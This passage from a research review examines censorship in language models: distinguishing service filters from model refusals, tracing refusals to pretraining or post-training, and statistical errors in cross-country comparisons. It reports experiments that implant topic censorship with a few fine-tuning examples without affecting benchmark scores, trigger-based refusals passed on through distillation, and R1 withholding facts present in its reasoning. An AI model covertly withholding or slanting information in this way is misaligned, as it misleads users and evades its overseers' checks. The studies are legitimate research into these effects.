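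Other faults can look like a filter. Baidu sometimes sent a full answer but displayed only a word or two, which a slow browser could have caused. The researchers ruled this out because particular queries produced the same effect across runs. Checking for text that vanishes also misses any filter that acts before text is sent.

**Identical wording for unrelated questions** is a much less reliable sign of a filter. Ablove and colleagues recorded one refusal sentence 36 times in DeepSeek's service without any blocking signal in the traffic. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 gives exactly the same sentence when it runs from downloaded weights. R1 also gives template-like political answers without its usual written reasoning, so a reply from the model itself can look as if another program inserted it.

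On Doubao, the filter's message, "Sorry, I can't answer your question", is hard to tell apart from the model's own refusals, one of which begins "I can't answer this question". The only reliable way to distinguish them was to check the traffic and the pop-up notifications.

**The same result on every run** may come from an input filter or from the model itself. A model may refuse a question every time if its training strongly favours refusal, or if its settings make it always choose the most likely next word. In Dai and colleagues' repeated tests, DeepSeek refused nearly the same Wikipedia pages each time, but this consistency alone doesn't show whether a filter or the model was responsible. Varying results don't rule out a filter either, since most output blocks varied between runs.

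Fast replies are another possible sign of a filter. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt and colleagues found that moderated responses arrived sooner than others and were about half as long, and concluded that filtering happened early. But even without a filter, a model needs less time to write a short refusal than a full answer. The time before the first word appears would be a better measure, although network delays affect that too.

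A filter is almost certainly responsible for a missing answer if the model's answer appears in the traffic, a filter code interrupts it, and the model answers the same question when run from its downloaded weights.

### Why a service may use both

Ablove and colleagues argue that Chinese companies add filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy the law. For example, they asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, had lost his post. In one run, the model denied that he had been dismissed and called the change a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it acknowledged the dismissal and cited reports about the reasons.

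The researchers noted only 57 refusals written by the models themselves, compared with about 1,400 blocks by the filters across the five services. They did not study the models' refusals systematically, so 57 may be too low. The filters also stopped many questions before the models could respond, so the comparison doesn't show how often the models would have refused without the filters.

### Gemini with and without its default filters

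American companies use external filters too. In 2024, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* examined the web page of Microsoft's Copilot and found signs of a separate layer that replaced answers to election questions with a message suggesting a Bing search. The layer appeared in May of that year.

Google lets developers adjust some of Gemini's filters, which allows a more direct test. Noels and colleagues tested Gemini with these filters off and then at the default setting, which blocks content the filter rates medium risk or higher. Of the 14 models in their study, only Gemini and DeepSeek returned moderation errors, and Gemini returned them far more often with the default filters on.

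The two tests used different releases of Gemini, but the rise in moderation errors still points to the filters, because such errors come from a filter in any release. A cleaner test would give the same release the same questions on the same day and change only the filter setting.

Google keeps a filter for "core harms" that developers can't disable, so some filtering remains even when the adjustable filters are off. The default setting also differs from the consumer app. Noels and colleagues call this setting "Gemini (UI)", short for user interface, but they reached it through the API, so their results may miss the effects of the app's own instructions and search.

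### What a refusal rate includes

Studies that handle filters differently can report different refusal rates for the same service. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 sensitive questions. The filter blocks 200 before they reach the model, and the model refuses 80 of the other 800. With the filter off, the model would also refuse 120 of the 200 blocked questions.

| Method | Calculation | Refusal rate | What it measures |
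|---|---|---|---|
| Count filter errors as refusals | (200 + 80) / 1,000 | 28% | How often a user of the service gets no answer |
| Exclude questions that return an error | 80 / 800 | 10% | How often the model refuses the questions that get past the filter |
| Turn the filter off | (120 + 80) / 1,000 | 20% | How often the model itself refuses |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 28% is useful for describing what people can find out from the service, while the 20% is better for studying the effects of training. Excluding the errors can be misleading because a filter blocks some of the most sensitive questions, and the more of these it blocks, the more open the model appears.

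Published studies treat possible filtering differently. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, by Lipphardt and colleagues, counted error messages and empty responses as refusals. Noels and colleagues included errors in the total but also reported them separately. Naseh and colleagues ran R1 from its weights, so their tests did not include the company's filters.

These choices can distort comparisons between countries. In the dataset that Noels and colleagues started from, Gemini's adjustable filters were off, while DeepSeek's API still returned moderation errors. In the example above, a Chinese service with its filter on would have a rate of 28% and an American model with its filter off would have a rate of 20%, even if the two models and their filters behaved identically.

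## Are refusals learned from pretraining text or trained in afterwards?

If a model still refuses when it runs without filters or hidden instructions, the cause is in its weights, which both pretraining and post-training shape. For DeepSeek's models, the best evidence points to post-training. R1 and V3 share a pretrained model, but V3 censored only 13.4% of the prompts that R1 censored, counting both refusals and state-aligned answers. Pretraining text does affect how favourably models describe governments, but the studies that show this provide little evidence about refusals.

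### What each explanation predicts

Pretraining text could lead to refusals through missing facts or through examples of people and chatbots declining to discuss a subject. In post-training, a developer can teach a model to decline directly. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If refusals come from pretraining text | If refusals come from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Most refusals in the language with the most censored text, whoever built the model | Refusals in several languages, mainly in models whose developers trained for them |
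| Missing knowledge | The model lacks the facts in every kind of task | The model uses the facts in some tasks and withholds them in others |
| The model before post-training | It already avoids the same subjects | It avoids them much less or not at all |
| Related models | Models built on the same pretrained model refuse alike | Such models can differ greatly |

The prediction about language is the weakest because a developer may do most of its post-training in one language, so a gap between languages could come from either stage. Pan and Xu found a smaller gap between languages than between Chinese and non-Chinese models, which fits post-training better. But models carry what they learn in one language into others. That could explain why R1 censored 61% of the test prompts in Farsi, a language in which Chinese censors have little influence.

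A single refusal can result from both pretraining text and later training. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about Tiananmen, the model might also decline questions about other protests because its pretraining text links them to Tiananmen.

### State media in the training text

The most detailed evidence on pretraining comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers combined 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to Chinese government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web crawls, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles.

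About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those websites would still train on most of this text.

Counting by web address gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a different set of web crawls and found that 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages came from known state media outlets. This method misses copies of state media text on other websites, which probably explains much of the gap. State media can make up a much larger share of pages in languages with little online text. Outlets from all countries together supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the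 Turkmen pages.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised state media. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. These rates were at least as high as those for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web.

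On average, the models refused to complete 63 of the 1,000 state media phrases and 40 of the 993 ordinary ones. The researchers left these refusals out of the memorisation rates and did not investigate their causes.

### Adding state media to Llama 2

Finding state media in a training dataset doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text. They made three versions:

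- one trained on news articles that the government had scripted
- one trained on other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date
- one trained on ordinary Chinese web pages

All three models then received the same post-training on English instructions, as did a copy of Llama 2 with no added Chinese text. Only the added pretraining text differed, so it must have caused any consistent difference in their answers.

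GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the copy's on 144 prompts about China and judged which were more favourable to the government. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version's answers in Chinese were more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the added text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The scripted articles also changed answers in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean, which shares less of its writing system with Simplified Chinese.

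In one example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy of Llama 2 answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China's socialist system a form of democracy. The experiment shows that pretraining text can produce state-aligned answers like this one, but it doesn't show whether the same text can produce refusals, because the researchers measured only how favourable the answers were.

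The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of state media in ordinary training. The scripted articles came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and later data tends to influence a model more. A commercial developer would normally mix such articles with the rest of the training data.

### The audit of 37 countries

Waight and colleagues also checked whether state media had a similar effect outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy would affect much of the text in that language. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about 134 prompts on each country, in both English and the national language. They used a judge model to identify which answer was more favourable to the country.

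The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government. American companies have no obvious reason to train their models to praise the government of Turkmenistan in Turkmen, so pretraining text is a more plausible cause than post-training.

The researchers repeated the test with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, in case answers in the national language looked favourable only because English-language text is unusually critical of authoritarian governments. The pattern remained. It did not appear when they used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so the models weren't simply more positive about every government in those languages. The result is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

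The commercial models in the paper are now old. Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. Every current model also gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The current models completed state media phrases far more often than the old ones did, and again at least as often as ordinary web text.

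Messing also ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages. The language of the question doesn't easily explain why it came first in English. DeepSeek may have trained the model to answer this way, or its English answers may reflect what it learned from Chinese text.

None of these results is about refusals. Noels and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and censored pretraining text is one possible reason. Repeating the Llama 2 experiment and counting refusals would test this explanation directly.

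### One language in two scripts

Switching a question from Chinese to English changes its wording and grammar as well as how much of the underlying training text was censored. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), Ahmed and Knockel proposed comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese instead. People in mainland China, where censorship is strict, mainly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, who have had more freedom online, mainly write in Traditional characters.

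The same Chinese sentence can be written in Simplified or Traditional characters. Many characters have different encodings in the two scripts, so a model receives different input. Taiwan, for example, is 台湾 in Simplified and 台灣 in Traditional. If a model was trained on mostly censored text in one script and freer text in the other, its answers to the same question should differ between scripts.

Ahmed and Knockel also checked whether censored text reaches the usual training data. They searched Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use to make many training datasets, for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from 325 of them.

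The full study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), covered seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers compared refusal rates, the sentiment of the answers and word associations. They also trained a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored text with 91% accuracy.

Every model showed a statistically significant difference between Simplified and Traditional Chinese on at least one measure. Answers to questions in Simplified Chinese were generally more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text. For example, when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese people. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

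A model could meet this standard without refusing more often in Simplified Chinese, so the study is better evidence that script affects answers in general than that it affects refusals.

Censorship is also not the only difference between the scripts:

- Much Traditional text comes from Taiwan, where many writers oppose the Chinese government. Some of the gap may reflect their views instead of censorship on the mainland.
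- Mainland and Taiwanese writers often use different words for the same thing. A question that changes only the characters may read naturally in one script and oddly in the other.
- Developers may have used more post-training examples in one script.
- A model may treat Simplified characters as a sign that the user is in mainland China and answer more cautiously.

The researchers partly addressed the last point by asking questions in English and requesting the answer in one of the two scripts. This reduced the differences but did not remove them, so the script of the answer seems to matter as well as the script of the question.

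### One pretrained model, two refusal rates

DeepSeek's models allow a more direct test, because R1 and V3 share pretraining but differ in post-training. If pretraining text determined what they avoid, they should avoid roughly the same questions. Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the 10,030 English prompts they had selected because R1 censored them. They also tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning that it trained them on R1's outputs.

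| Model | Pretrained model underneath | Prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 100% (because of how the prompts were chosen) |
| V3 | DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% |
| Four distilled models | Alibaba's Qwen | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| Two distilled models | Meta's Llama | 0.15% and 0.25% |

V3 gave state-aligned answers to 12.92% of the prompts and refused 0.48%. Most of its refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

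The selection of prompts exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3, but probably not by much, since R1 also censored most of the new, unselected questions on the same topics. The two models share the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the rest of the gap.

The comparison between R1 and V3 is somewhat uncertain because the researchers ran R1 themselves but used V3 through Microsoft's Azure service. An extra filter on Azure would more likely have raised V3's refusal rate than lowered it, but hidden instructions or different settings could have done either.

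### Empty reasoning

R1 normally writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers. Naseh and colleagues found nothing between the markers in its censored responses, whether these were refusals or state-aligned answers.

Ordinary web text is unlikely to teach a model to leave the space between its reasoning markers empty on certain subjects. A reasoning model learns to use these markers in post-training, so it probably learns to leave them empty then too. For example, DeepSeek may have trained R1 on sensitive questions paired with short approved answers and no reasoning.

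Naseh and colleagues showed that training of this kind can work with very few examples. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a small number of censored responses about Taiwan. They then tested it on 200 other prompts about Taiwan:

| Censored examples added | Test prompts censored |
|---|---|
| 10 state-aligned answers, chosen at random | 82.0% |
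| 10 state-aligned answers, chosen for variety | 84.5% |
| 10 copies of one refusal sentence, each with a different prompt | 98.5% |
| 30 state-aligned answers, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples are about 1% of the training set. The identical refusals worked best, possibly because one fixed sentence is easier to learn than ten different answers. The added examples had little effect on the model's mathematics and science scores, so a developer checking only those scores would not notice the change.

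The model also began to censor more prompts on other sensitive Chinese subjects, and it sometimes left out its reasoning on unrelated science questions. A developer who trains a model to avoid one subject may therefore make it avoid others by accident.

The experiment used Qwen, a Chinese model that Alibaba had already post-trained. Qwen may have needed only a little more training to give answers it had learned before, and an American model might need more examples.

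### Knowledge that a model has but withholds

If a model states a fact in one task and refuses to give it in another, missing data can't explain the refusal. This rules out the simplest version of the pretraining explanation, in which censors removed the facts before the model could learn them, but pretraining could still have taught the model to avoid the subject in certain contexts.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for withheld knowledge by comparing R1's reasoning with its answers. They collected 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1, in Mandarin through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each one as a social issue in China. Twelve requests produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72 topics, or 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none.

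Many of these 72 answers avoided criticism of the government or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China had the same result. But if the true rate for such topics were also 11%, a sample of 20 would still have about a one in ten chance of containing no cases.

The word count is weak evidence that R1 had learned the facts. All the words came from the request, so R1 could have copied them into its reasoning without having learned anything about the topic. An answer can also discuss the topic without using those words. A stronger test would be to look for correct details that appear in the reasoning but in neither the request nor the answer, such as the date of a protest or the name of an arrested lawyer. The answers also came through DeepSeek's API, where a filter could have replaced some of them.

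The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have produced. Words such as "transparency" and "government" were often missing from R1's answers but present in V3's. But V3 also censors some subjects, and some of the missing words, such as "objective" and "dimension", may reflect only a difference in style between the two models.

Naseh and colleagues found that R1's reasoning was empty in censored responses, while Qiu and colleagues found words from the topic in the reasoning for every request that R1 answered. This apparent disagreement could be due to differences in language, access path or kind of request. Naseh and colleagues also found high rates of open blocking in R1 itself. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly attribute those rates to the distilled models, and so suggest that their own low rate is due to the choice of model. A more likely reason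 is that they did not count a state-aligned answer if it mentioned the topic.

Two studies from earlier sections give better evidence of withholding. Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek Wikipedia pages on China-sensitive subjects, and it often declined to repeat them, although repeating them required no knowledge of the subjects. A filter may have caused some of these refusals. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models could correctly classify many requests that they refused to help with, so misunderstanding doesn't explain those refusals.

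### Comparing a model before and after post-training

The most direct test would ask a model the same political questions before and after post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for political opinions, using OLMo 3, an American model whose developer has published its training data and several intermediate versions.

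The researchers asked each version whether it agreed with 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare. They used 72 variations of the wording and instructions for each statement and collected 30 answers to each variation. They combined the results into scores on eight policy issues.

OLMo 3 leaned the same way on each issue before and after post-training, but more strongly after. Before post-training, the model's opinions correlated with those in its pretraining text at about 0.92. After the first stage of post-training, they correlated with those in that stage's data at 0.96. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened opinions the model already held.

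The weaker opinions before post-training may be partly an effect of the test. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and often doesn't follow instructions, and as a result many of its answers are inconsistent or unusable. The correlations also can't show which dataset had more influence, because the pretraining and post-training data lean the same way on all eight issues.

Opinions about childcare may also develop differently from refusals to discuss Tiananmen. OLMo 3's developer had no known reason to change the model's views on childcare, while Chinese rules require services to refuse certain questions. Ceron and colleagues tested only in English and did not measure refusals.

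Researchers could adapt the method that Waight and colleagues used with Llama 2. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights from before post-training. Researchers could train one of these models on a small set of ordinary instructions with no political content, then compare its refusals with those of the developer's finished version. If the researchers' version answered questions that the finished one declined, the developer's post-training would be the likely cause of those refusals.

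### Training on another country's model

Distillation is common, so a refusal could spread from one country's models to another's. R1's distilled models suggest that this doesn't happen automatically. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples, yet they censored at most 0.30% of the prompts that R1 had censored. In most of these cases, the model wrote some reasoning and then refused, often when asked about Tiananmen. Some censored examples may have been in the training data.

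Yadav and colleagues found a gap between Chinese and American prompts in the distilled Llama 3.3 70B but not in the original, which is the one small sign of inheritance.

According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the American company CTGT trained a model on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer Chinese model, and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Judge models from four American companies assessed the responses. DeepSeek's model often refused the sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China, and the distilled model did not.

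In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, writes that the company used DeepSeek's model to teach finance tasks to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The resulting model gave the same political answers as the original GPT-OSS. The choice of training examples probably explains much of this result, because finance problems rarely show how DeepSeek responds to a question about Xinjiang. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

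The distillation method also matters. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teacher models to refuse whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger, such as a set of three common words. They then trained student models either on the teacher's written responses or to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Neither method showed the students any examples of the triggered refusal.

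| Student | Refusals before training | After learning from responses | After matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

(The figures are refusal rates on prompts that contain the trigger.)

A teacher model's written response contains only the words it produced. The full set of probabilities also shows which other words were likely, which can reveal a tendency to refuse even when the teacher answers. Companies that buy responses through an API usually train on text alone. Open weights also provide the probabilities, so a company that downloads a Chinese model could copy more of its behaviour than one that uses the API.

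A refusal tied to a political subject loosely resembles a triggered refusal, because both appear only under certain conditions. But the triggers in the experiment were arbitrary words or numbers, whereas a political subject is connected to many other things a model has learned.

Broader traits may pass more easily through unrelated text. Anthropic describes a student model that acquired a preference for owls from a teacher model by training only on number sequences the teacher had written. This happened only when the two models shared a base model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS don't share one, so CTGT's result doesn't rule out inheritance between more closely related models.

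These results make the case of Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 harder to interpret. Aleph Alpha linked the Chinese Communist Party positions in the model's responses to training examples from DeepSeek and Qwen models. The Taiwan experiment shows that a few political examples can have a large effect, but those examples made up 1% to 3% of the training set. The DeepSeek and Qwen examples were a far smaller share of Nvidia's training set, and if they contained no political questions, they are an unlikely source of the party's positions.

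### When only the finished model is available

Researchers usually have only the finished model, without its training data or earlier versions. They can still measure how much missing knowledge could contribute to refusals by asking each question twice, the second time with a short text that contains the answer. If a model refuses 40% of the questions without the text and 34% with it, supplying the facts removed only six percentage points of refusals, and missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the remaining 34. The added text could itself trigger refusals, so researchers should also test the method on ordinary subjects.

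Comparing related models can narrow down the cause further. If two models were built from the same pretrained model and only one refuses, post-training is the likely reason, provided that neither has a filter. If both refuse, the cause could be their shared pretraining or similar post-training. This method depends on knowing how the models are related, which companies don't always disclose.

Examining a model's internal workings doesn't by itself show whether the model learned a refusal in pretraining or post-training, because both change the same weights. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model declines a question about Taiwan, but would need to look for the same pattern in an earlier version to tell when the model learned it.

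Refusals from closed models could also come from a filter. If a model refuses in only one language, the cause could be censored pretraining text, post-training in that language or a keyword filter. Censored text is a less likely cause when the model refuses in many languages, but the refusals could still come from either post-training or a filter that covers all of those languages.

Even strong evidence that a refusal was trained in after pretraining doesn't show that the developer intended it. Ten training examples copied unnoticed from another company's model could have the same effect as ten that the developer wrote to satisfy a regulator. A researcher would need the developer's training records to tell which happened.

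## Which statistical errors mislead comparisons between countries?

Thousands of responses can still provide little evidence about countries if they come from only a few models and a limited set of questions. An analysis that ignores this makes a difference look far more certain than it is. Other errors come from the choice of scale, questions that become more sensitive in translation, and attributing differences to a country without ruling out other causes. Earlier sections covered two more errors, unequal detector error and selecting questions by the responses they get.

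### Eight models are a small sample

Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models to find out whether the Chinese ones are especially cautious about politics or just more cautious in general. They used 116 harmful requests in English. Half were political, such as requests for help manipulating an election, and the rest covered other topics, such as cybercrime.

| Model | Refused, political | Refused, non-political | Difference (points) |
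|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% | −34.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% | −63.5 |
| **All four American models** | 64.7% | 94.3% | −29.6 |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100% | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% | −20.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% | −12.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% | −8.6 |
| **All four Chinese models** | 88.8% | 100% | −11.2 |

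The Chinese models refused more requests of both kinds. To see whether their lead is larger on politics, the researchers subtracted the gap on non-political requests from the gap on political ones. This is a difference-in-differences:

(C_pol − A_pol) − (C_non − A_non) = (88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 points

Here C and A are the refusal rates of the Chinese and American models, for political and non-political requests.

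The estimate of 18.4 points uses 924 responses. If they were all independent, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 4 points, and the estimate would be very strong evidence. But the responses come from only eight models, and 116 responses from one cautious model are weaker evidence about its country than one response from each of 116 models would be. The main uncertainty is whether four other Chinese models and four other American ones would give a similar result.

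Liu and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a permutation test. If the developer's country made no difference, the labels "Chinese" and "American" would be arbitrary, and any four of the eight models could have been labeled "Chinese". There are 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose those four. The researchers calculated the difference-in-differences for each choice and found that 17 of the 70 were at least as large as the real estimate, which gives a p-value of 0.243. A gap of this size would not be unusual even if country had no effect.

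Judging from the published rates, this count appears to include large gaps in either direction. Only about 9 of the 70 assignments put the "Chinese" group ahead by 18.4 points or more, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.13. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With so few models, the test can't produce a very small p-value. Even if every Chinese model had a higher value in the last column than every American one, the one-sided p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014. The minimum is 1/20 with three models from each country and 1/6 with two, so comparing two against two can never reach significance, however large the gap.

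The estimate also depends heavily on two models. Gemini refused 84% of the non-political requests but only 21% of the political ones, and GPT-4o has the next-largest difference. Without GPT-4o the estimate falls to 16.8 points, and with both models removed it is −0.9. Testing more models, and choosing them before seeing any results, is a better remedy than dropping unusual ones. Gemini is an American model like the other three, and dropping both models leaves only 15 possible assignments, so the p-value could not fall below 0.067.

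Testing more models improves a comparison between countries only if the models are reasonably independent. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They warn that models from one developer share training pipelines, which can inflate apparent differences between developers. Likewise, results from ten versions of Qwen would be evidence mostly about Alibaba rather than Chinese models in general.

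### Why repeated answers add little

Pan and Xu asked most of their models each of 145 questions 100 times, producing 14,500 responses per model. The repetitions show how consistently a model responds to each question, but not how it would respond to a different one. If a model has already refused a question about Liu Xiaobo 95 times, a 96th refusal adds almost no information.

The design effect measures how much information repetition wastes:

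design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. ρ is 0 if those answers are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if the model answers each question the same way every time. With 100 answers per question and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2. The 14,500 responses then carry about as much information as 14,500 / 80.2 ≈ 181 independent ones.

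The margin of error depends heavily on the sample size, n. For a refusal rate of 36%, about the same as DeepSeek's, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / n), which is 0.8 percentage points if n is 14,500 and 7 points if n is 181.

Asking more questions is a better use of money than asking the same ones again:

| Questions | Answers to each | Responses | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1 | 145 | 145 |
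| 145 | 10 | 1,450 | 177 |
| 145 | 100 | 14,500 | 181 |
| 290 | 5 | 1,450 | 345 |

Pan and Xu avoided this error by treating each question, not each response, as one observation. Their published standard errors imply an average correlation of about 0.85, so the assumed 0.8 is realistic.

Repeating each question a few times is still useful because models do not always answer the same way. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can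 cut it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, to remove variation in its answers. Lowering it makes the results steadier but can change the refusal rate. A model that refuses a question 60% of the time at its normal temperature may refuse it every time at a temperature of zero.

Translations of one question aren't independent either. Miller describes a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the shared content raised it to 1.62. The 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Similarly, the 156,486 responses that Noels and colleagues collected concern only 2,371 people.

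When two models answer the same questions, researchers can recover some precision by comparing them question by question. If SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two models' refusal rates each have a standard error of 3.6 points, as they would with a 36% refusal rate and an effective sample of 181. The standard error of the difference is 5.1 points if the pairing is ignored, but 3.6 points if the paired results have a correlation of 0.5 and the calculation accounts for it.

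### Clustering by question and by model

A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between responses in the same group and assumes only that the groups are independent. The choice of group determines what the result applies to.

In one analysis, Liu and colleagues found that asking for help with organising others raised Chinese models' refusals by 18.8 points more when the activity was political than when it was not. The p-value is 0.037 with clustering by topic, which tests whether these four models would behave similarly on other topics. It is 0.26 with clustering by model, which tests whether other Chinese models would behave like these four and is therefore the figure needed for a claim about Chinese models in general.

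A mixed model can handle several kinds of group at once. The Oversight Board used one to compare jurisdictions that restrict political speech with permissive ones:

log-odds of refusal = baseline + effect of restrictive laws + model offset + jurisdiction offset + target offset

The odds of refusal are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Each offset allows one AI model, jurisdiction or target of criticism to have an unusually high or low refusal rate. The analysis estimates how much these offsets vary and includes that variation when calculating uncertainty. The Board had thousands of responses but only ten jurisdictions, which helps explain the wide interval around its odds ratio of 8.6 (2.8 to 27).

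As the Board describes it, the mixed model gives each AI model its own baseline but assumes that restrictive laws affect all of them equally. The results don't fit that assumption well, since Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material in either group, while Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 16% to 59%. Estimating a separate effect for each AI model (a random slope) would be more realistic and probably widen the interval.

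### Percentage points and odds can disagree

Which country's models seem more sensitive to politics can depend on whether the change in refusals is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose that making a request political raises refusals from 2% to 10% in one country's models and from 40% to 60% in another's. The second country's models seem more sensitive in percentage points, because their refusals rise by 20 points and the first country's by 8. In odds, the first country's models seem more sensitive, because their odds of refusal rise by a factor of about 5.4 (from 0.020 to 0.111), compared with 2.25 (from 0.67 to 1.5) for the second country's.

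A comparison of two effects is an interaction, and its direction can depend on the scale used. Liu and colleagues describe the effect of organising as roughly twice as large in Chinese models as in American ones, at 27.1 percentage points against 14.5. Measured in odds, the effect is larger in the American models. Their rate rose from 0.5% to 15.0%, which multiplies the odds by about 35, while the Chinese rate rose from 32.6% to 59.7%, which multiplies them by about 3.

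The odds ratio of 35 is very uncertain, because a rate of 0.5% is only about two refusals. Odds ratios also depend on what the analysis accounts for. The researchers' regression, which accounts for differences between models and topics, gives 33 for the Chinese models.

The 18.4-point estimate from the eight-model comparison also reverses when refusals are compared by odds, because the gap between the Chinese and American models is then larger for non-political requests than for political ones. For political requests, the Chinese models' odds of refusal were about 4.3 times the American models' odds. The Chinese models refused every non-political request, so their odds for those requests are infinite. Even if one of them had answered a single non-political request, the odds ratio would be about 14.

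Percentage points are easier for users to interpret because they show how many more requests the models refuse out of every 100. Odds ratios account better for rates near 0% or 100%, but they can make a handful of refusals look like a huge effect. Researchers should publish the underlying rates and choose their main scale in advance. If an interaction reverses on the other scale, they should say so.

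### When a translated question measures something else

"What is the sea between Korea and Japan called?" is an ordinary geography question when asked in English, but asking it in Korean raises a political dispute, because South Korea objects to the name "Sea of Japan". A model that answers in English and refuses in Korean may be avoiding the dispute rather than being more cautious in Korean generally.

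Psychologists face the same problem when they translate a questionnaire. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper from 2025, explains the requirement of measurement invariance: test items must measure the same thing in different groups. The paper applies the idea to personality tests, but it carries over to refusals:

P(refusal | caution, language) = P(refusal | caution)

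Two equally cautious models should be equally likely to refuse the question, whatever language each is asked in. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that caution affect the chance of refusal equally strongly in each language. The baseline chance of refusal can still differ between languages, so researchers couldn't compare average refusal rates.

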